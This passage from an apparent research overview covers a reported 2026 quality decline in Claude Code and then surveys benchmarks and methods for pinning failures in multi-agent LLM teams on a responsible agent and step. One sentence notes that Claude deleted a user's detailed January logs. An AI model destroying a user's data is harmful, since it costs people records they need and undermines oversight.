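According to Anthropic's dates, none of the three changes was active between 10 and 16 April. Fortune (2026) was still reporting angry complaints from users on 14 April, but many of those complaints may have been about earlier weeks, and some users may not have installed the update.

Reports of trouble in February are harder to explain. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) used Claude to analyse logs from 6,852 Claude Code sessions and dated the start of the decline to that month. The analysis linked the decline to an update that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News as bcherny that this update affected only the display. He pointed instead to the lower default effort and to a February change that let the model decide how long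 to think. That February change isn't among the three in Anthropic's later account.

The analysis's author objected that the decline had occurred with effort at its maximum and the February change switched off. If that is right, neither of Cherny's explanations accounts for the decline in those sessions. But the evidence comes from one user's logs, and Claude had deleted the detailed January logs that would have served as the baseline.

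Outside measurements don't settle how large the decline was. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, quotes a security firm's chief executive who said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, but the article doesn't explain how they measured it. It also cites tests in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1, which is hardly evidence of a decline.

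Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. The company denies that it intentionally degrades its models, and the faults it describes are specific enough to be plausible causes. But it deliberately gave up some quality for speed and lower usage when it reduced the default effort, so the denial is true only if "models" excludes product settings.

Outsiders can sometimes detect changes to a model's servers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) repeatedly requested a single token and its probability from 189 services, and found 37 suspected changes at seven providers in just over four months. The method is cheap, but it doesn't show whether a change did harm, and it would miss a fault in a harness like Claude Code if the underlying service stayed the same.

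### Did the remedies from 2025 help?

After the first episode, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous tests on production systems and better tools for investigating users' reports. These may have helped in 2026, since Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that its API and the software running the models were unaffected. It doesn't say which tests made this possible.

The earlier remedies didn't prevent the same difficulty from returning, partly because they mostly addressed the servers, while the new problems arose in the harness. Early complaints were again hard to distinguish from normal variation, and neither evaluations nor use by staff reproduced the problems at first. The tests of the instruction to write less were still inadequate, since a broader set of evaluations did find the drop. The lower reasoning effort was a different kind of mistake, because internal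 tests had shown a small loss and the company misjudged how much users would mind.

Anthropic now promises that more of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code, and that it will run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt. It also says it will release risky changes gradually and keep removing prompt lines to measure their effects. Removing a single line, like making any single repair, may show no improvement if another line does the same damage.

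## Finding the decisive mistake in a team of language-model agents

A team of language-model agents divides a task into roles. One agent may plan, another search the web, a third write code and a fourth check the result. They usually take turns, so each run leaves a log of numbered steps in plain text. If the final answer is wrong, failure attribution means using this log to identify the responsible agent and the step where it went wrong.

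People can read such a log, unlike the vectors inside a VLM, but it may be very long, and each agent builds on what the others wrote. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of agent teams by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), describes how an invented fact or a misrouted message can pass through several rounds and cause further errors that hide the first one.

### 184 failed runs with one culprit each

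*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for this task. It contains 184 logs of failed runs, mostly on questions that require web research. Of these logs, 126 have at most 10 steps and come from teams that a program called CaptainAgent assembled for each question. The other 58 have up to 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a fixed team of five agents.

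Three experts labelled the logs in three rounds. First, each took a third of the logs, named one agent and one step per log, and marked the cases they were unsure about, which were 15–30% of the total. They then discussed the unsure cases until they all agreed. Finally, each expert checked another's labels. The work took 84 hours, or almost half an hour per log. In many runs several agents had made mistakes, and the experts had to pick the most serious one, which Zhang and colleagues admit can be subjective.

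GPT-4o then did the same task in three ways. In the first, it received the whole log at once. In the second, it received one step at a time until it found a mistake. In the third, it received the whole log and chose which half contained the mistake, then kept halving the chosen part until one step was left. The table shows its percentage accuracy when it also had the correct answer to the original question.

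| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log | 54.3 | 12.5 | 55.2 | 5.3 |
| One step at a time | 35.2 | 25.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 |
| Repeated halving | 44.1 | 24.0 | 51.7 | 6.9 |

GPT-4o was better at naming the right agent when it read the whole log, but on short logs this method named the right step less often than random choice would. On long logs, the difference between 5.3% and 7.0% amounts to a single log. For runs of more than 90 steps, all three methods had an accuracy close to zero.

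The results were more useful in aggregate. All three methods attributed failures to Magentic-One's web-browsing agent most often, as the experts did. A developer could use this to decide which agent to improve, even though most of the individual attributions were wrong.

### Newer models and injected faults

Newer models do much better on the same benchmark. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* tested several using only prompting. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the right step in 52.4% of short logs and 35.7% of long ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46.0% of short logs and 39.3% of long ones. Claude Opus 5 identified the right agent in 82.1% of long logs. These percentages are based on only 63 short and 28 long logs, so the best models are a few logs apart.

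Classifiers trained on labelled failures score much higher. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports 63.3% accuracy at identifying the right step on a benchmark with automatically produced labels, where the best earlier method reached 52.7%. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports about 90% on Who&When Pro, a collection of 6,257 failures that researchers caused by injecting a fault into a run. Duan and colleagues also tested both methods on natural failures, in which the agents made their own mistakes. The CatchBench row in the table uses 126 logs from Who&When.

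| Benchmark | Failures | Random | Qwen2.5-14B, prompted | ASCon | RecordRoute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro | Injected | 31.1 | 62.3 | 77.1 | 88.5 |
| TraceElephant | Natural | 8.7 | 23.9 | 18.8 | 27.1 |
| CatchBench | Natural | 11.9 | 18.3 | 34.9 | 37.5 |

The trained methods had far fewer natural failures to learn from, which explains part of the drop. But the prompted Qwen model was not trained on any of the benchmarks, and its accuracy fell too, so the injected faults are probably easier to find than the natural ones.

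When researchers inject a fault, they know where it is, so nobody has to argue about the label. But an injected step may look different from an ordinary mistake. *CatchBench* (2026) therefore checks that a simple method that looks only for traces of the injection cannot find its injected faults.

RecordRoute's results on Who&When Pro suggest that this risk is real. The method uses no language model and compares steps by their words and letter sequences. When Duan and colleagues masked the content words, it still found 86.8% of the faulty steps, so it can't have depended much on what those steps claimed. On agent systems it had not trained on, it found 49.0%, slightly less than the 49.4% that always choosing the last step would have found.

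### One log, three definitions

Researchers define the responsible step differently, which is another reason to be careful with these scores. Suppose a team has to work out how old a bridge was when it closed in 2010. The bridge opened in 1976, so the right answer is 34 years.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for the opening year |
| 2 | Searcher | Misreads a web page and reports 1967 |
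| 3 | Analyst | Accepts 1967 and calculates 43 years |
| 4 | Checker | Approves the result without opening the page |
| 5 | Planner | Submits 43 years |

The *Mechanistic Study* defines the responsible step as the earliest one whose error causes the failure. Here that is step 2, where the wrong year entered the log.

Zhang and colleagues look for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run after someone corrects what agent $i$ did at step $t$. For a failed run, the decisive error is

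$$(i^*,t^*)=\arg\min_{(i,t)}\bigl\{\,t \;:\; Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0\,\bigr\}$$

If the searcher had reported 1976, the analyst would have calculated 34 years, so this is step 2 again.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. The analyst or the checker could still have caught the mistake after step 2, and the checker could still have caught it after step 3, so failure became inevitable only at step 4.

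The first two definitions can also point to different steps. Suppose the analyst has old notes that give the same wrong year and trusts them more than the searcher. Correcting step 2 then doesn't change the result, because the analyst would still use 1967. The earliest correction that works is at step 3, where the analyst itself could have opened the page.

| Definition | Original run | Analyst has the same wrong year in its notes |
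|---|---|---|
| Earliest error that causes the failure | Step 2 | Step 2, arguably |
| Earliest correction that reverses it | Step 2 | Step 3 |
| Point after which every continuation fails | Step 4 | Step 4 |

Depending on the answer, the repair might be a better searcher, an analyst that consults the source, or a stricter checker. A method that always names the searcher in such cases would do well on Who&When and badly on TraceElephant, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues built on their definition. The *Mechanistic Study* uses Who&When's labels but words its own definition differently.

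Zhang and colleagues write that after a mistake is corrected, later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means every later step is correct, so correcting the very first mistake would always lead to success, even if that mistake was harmless. The experts can't have applied the rule this way, since they looked for the most serious mistake.

Chen's definition has the opposite problem. Agents are unpredictable, and the planner might reopen the web page at step 5, so strictly speaking nothing is inevitable until the team submits its answer. Chen and colleagues deal with this by considering each agent's role. The checker is to blame if its job was to catch this kind of mistake, but if its instructions covered only the format of the answer, the blame moves to an earlier step.

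### Three annotators who often disagree

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) doubt that most failures have a single cause. For their benchmark, MP-Bench, three people with years of experience in AI independently read 289 logs from CaptainAgent teams and Magentic-One and marked every step they thought had led to the failure. Of the steps that at least one person marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

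The analysts disagreed partly about what a good run looks like. In one example from the paper, one analyst expects the team to search the web first, while another thinks it can start by writing code, so they blame different steps.

These figures probably overstate the disagreement about which step was worst, because the annotators could mark any number of steps. If all three agree on the worst step and each also marks a different minor one, only a quarter of the marked steps have full agreement. Chen's annotators had to choose one agent and one step. Before any discussion, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is fairly good, but on many logs a method's answer could still differ from the official label and be as reasonable as an expert's.

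MP-Bench therefore scores rankings of the steps in each log. The best ranking starts with the steps that most annotators marked, and a model produces its ranking by analysing each log three times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the long logs, where a random ranking scores 0.13, and 0.79 on the short ones, where a random ranking scores 0.31. A perfect score is 1. Combining one answer from each of three models gave slightly better results than asking one model three times.

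In et al. conclude that models only seemed bad at this task because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. This is only partly convincing, because their score also gives credit for partial matches and they tested newer models than GPT-4o. Even on Who&When's single labels, the best models of 2026 name the right step about twice as often as GPT-4o on short logs and more than five times as often on long ones, so GPT-4o's limitations must have been a large part of the problem.

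### What each agent had in front of it

A Who&When log contains what each agent wrote, but not the instructions and messages it received. In the bridge example, the log wouldn't show whether the checker was supposed to open the web page, or whether it had the address. Chen and colleagues estimate that for at least 21% of the failures in Who&When, developers can't reliably find the responsible step from the outputs alone.

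Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, contains complete records of 220 failures, including every prompt, input and tool result. The runs come from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, a single coding agent whose planning and tool use count as separate components. To measure what the fuller records add, the researchers removed parts of them and had a language model examine the rest.

| Available to the model | Right agent | Right step |
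|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 66% | 30% |
| Without the description of the task and system | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues report a 76% relative gain in step accuracy, from 17% with outputs alone to about 30% with the complete record. This is a worthwhile gain from information that developers usually have anyway, but the model still named the wrong step in 70% of cases.

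Early mistakes were the hardest to find in Magentic-One. The model found the responsible step 8% of the time when it was in the first third of the run and 52% of the time when it was in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may have no visible effect until later steps fail, while a late mistake often contradicts something already in the log.

### A graph of which steps depend on which

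Some methods try to work back from the visible symptoms. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, do this with a dependency graph, in four stages:

1. A language model lists the steps that look wrong and explains why.
2. It draws an arrow from an earlier step to a later one if it judges that the later step would not have happened without the earlier one, and that the earlier one was enough to bring it about.
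3. Using the graph, the log and the correct answer, it picks a likely decisive error.
4. A second model examines the steps connected to this one and estimates how much correcting each would improve the final answer.

For the last stage, the second model writes a corrected version of the log. Let $S_i$ be the similarity between the correct answer and the answer the model predicts if the first $i$ steps are corrected and the rest stay as they were. The value of correcting step $i$ is then

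$$\Delta S_i=S_i-S_{i-1}$$

In one log, a team of agents had to find the missing character in a short computer program. The web agent returned incomplete definitions of the programming language at step 8, the planner passed them on at step 9, and an assistant invented a solution from them at step 12. The fault entered at step 8, but the method chose step 12 because it estimated that correcting step 8 or 9 would reduce the problem without solving it. Wang and colleagues extend the definition of a decisive error so that, when no single correction is enough, it is the step whose correction helps most.

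The table shows step accuracy, averaged over six models and over the short and long logs in Who&When, with approximate costs. ECHO is an earlier method that Wang and colleagues had to rebuild from its description.

| Method | Right step | Time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 12.3% | 15 s | 6,000 |
| ECHO | 24.5% | 31 s | 12,000 |
| DCFA, first three stages | 30.1% | 32 s | 13,000 |
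| DCFA, all four stages | 32.7% | 300 s | 32,000 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first three stages, which together cost about as much as ECHO. The fourth stage takes more than eight times as long as the first three combined and adds less than three points on average.

The fourth stage also has a design weakness, because it can leave later steps inconsistent with the corrected ones. In the bridge example, correcting only the first two steps produces a log in which the searcher reports 1976 but the analyst still subtracts 1967, whereas a real analyst would have used the corrected year. The result therefore depends on how the second model handles the contradiction. Similarity may also be a poor measure here, because many text-comparison models rate "34 years" and "43 years" as nearly identical in meaning.

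A Shapley value averages over all repair orders, but the formula uses only one, from the first step to the last. In the introduction's two-component example, it would give all the credit to the later component in version one, where the repairs help only when made together, and to the earlier component in version two, where either repair is enough.

Using a newer model may help as much as adding a graph. With GPT-5, the complete method found the right step in 47.6% of short logs and 24.1% of long ones. GPT-5.6 Terra scored higher on both with a prompt alone. However, the two sets of tests didn't use exactly the same logs, and the graph might improve the newer model too.

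### Replaying the run with a correction

A replay tests a correction on the real system instead of guessing how the later agents would react. Chen and colleagues tested a replay method that picks candidate steps from the complete record, restarts the system at a candidate step, makes a change there, and uses the result to keep or reject the candidate. This resembles the component fixes that crowdworkers made in the captioning system, except that a program makes the changes.

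Replays raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% and agent accuracy from 65.9% to 66.7%. The method found the right step in about six more of the 220 logs. The number of extra model calls depends on how much of the run remains after the replayed step. A Magentic-One run in this benchmark takes 29 model calls on average, so replaying once from each of three candidate steps in the middle adds about 45 calls, plus any web searches.

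One replay per candidate step is weak evidence, because language models choose their words partly at random and the same team can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Suppose the team in the bridge example gets the right answer 30% of the time. Restarting it anywhere before the searcher's mistake gives it a fresh attempt, which has a 30% chance of success whatever the researcher changed. If a method tests four harmless early steps once each, there is a 76% chance that at least one replay succeeds. Since the decisive error is the earliest step whose correction makes the run succeed, a lucky replay would lead the method to pick a step that is too early.

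The remedy is to replay each candidate many times, with and without the correction. If a correction raises the success rate from 30% to 60%, a researcher needs about 40 replays of each kind to detect the difference four times out of five. For one step in the middle of a Magentic-One run, this takes around 1,200 model calls.

Even then, the definitions don't fit a random system very well. A correction that doubles the success rate has helped, but it hasn't "reversed" the failure as the formula defines it, and someone has to decide how large an increase counts. Replays also can't establish that every continuation fails, since twenty failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of up to 14%.

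Developers can remove most of the randomness from a rerun by setting the temperature to zero, but they would then be testing a different system from the one that failed. The web pages the agents read may also have changed since the original run.

The wording of the correction matters too. If the corrected step contains the final answer, later agents only have to copy it, so almost any step will look decisive. A fair correction gives an agent only what it should have known at that point. Such a correction is easy to write for a misread year but much harder for a bad plan.

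### Does the model contain the answer it doesn't give?

The *Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, published in October 2026, tests another explanation for poor results: a model may represent the location of the mistake internally but omit it from its output. The study used Who&When to test seven small open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

In the first experiment, each model read a log while the researchers recorded its internal state at the end of every step. They trained a probe on labelled logs to distinguish the responsible step from the others. On new logs, they predicted that the step with the highest probe score was the responsible one.

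The second experiment, called grafting, changes what the model writes. On the labelled logs, the researchers looked for attention heads that focus on the responsible step when the model is about to answer, and for the heads that contribute most to the answer. On a new log, they select a step by a vote across the first group of heads, then add a signal for that step's number to the second group. The new log doesn't need a label.

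The table shows step accuracy in per cent for four of the models, with the best of three prompting methods for comparison.

| Model and logs | Best prompt | Probe | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B, short | 23.8 | 36.5 | 38.1 |
| Qwen 7B, short | 14.3 | 47.6 | 30.2 |
| Llama 3B, short | 22.2 | 46.0 | 34.9 |
| Gemma 4B, short | 11.1 | 44.4 | 22.2 |
| Qwen 0.5B, long | 10.7 | 25.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen 7B, long | 7.1 | 28.6 | 10.7 |
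| Llama 3B, long | 7.1 | 28.6 | 25.0 |
| Gemma 4B, long | 7.1 | 21.4 | 17.9 |

Probes and grafting each beat the best prompt for all seven models on both kinds of log. The study calls the difference between probe and prompt performance a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

That name implies more than the probes can show. As with VLMs, a probe can read information that the model never uses. The probe also learned from labelled examples, which the prompted model did not have. A classifier trained on the same labels without a language model would be a fairer comparison. RecordRoute comes close to this. Using only words and letter sequences, it found the right step in 37.5% of Who&When's short logs, while the seven probes found it in 36.5% to 47.6%. The comparison is rough because the training and test logs differed, but much of what the probes picked up may have been in the wording of the logs.

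The choice of layer could also inflate the results. The researchers trained a separate probe at each of two places in every layer, or 56 probes for a 28-layer model, and they don't say how they chose the one to report. With only 28 long logs, a probe with a true accuracy of 15% will sometimes score 25% by luck, and the best of several dozen such probes is quite likely to score that high.

Grafting is better evidence, because the model's own attention identifies the step and the written answer improves. But the researchers used labels to select the heads, and those heads' vote largely determines the answer. The gain therefore shows only that some heads attend to the right step more often than the model names it. Those heads may not be detecting that the step is to blame. Grafting also made some results worse. With Qwen 7B on long logs, it named the right agent 32.1% of the time, compared with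 64.3% for the best prompt.

It is also unclear whether the gap exists in larger models. The study says that commercial models do only modestly better than small ones on long logs, but in its own figures the commercial models score 25–39% and the small ones 0–11% with the same kind of prompt. The best commercial models also did better than every probe on long logs. Commercial models' internal states aren't public, so outside researchers can't train probes on them to check whether they also contain information missing from the models' written answers.
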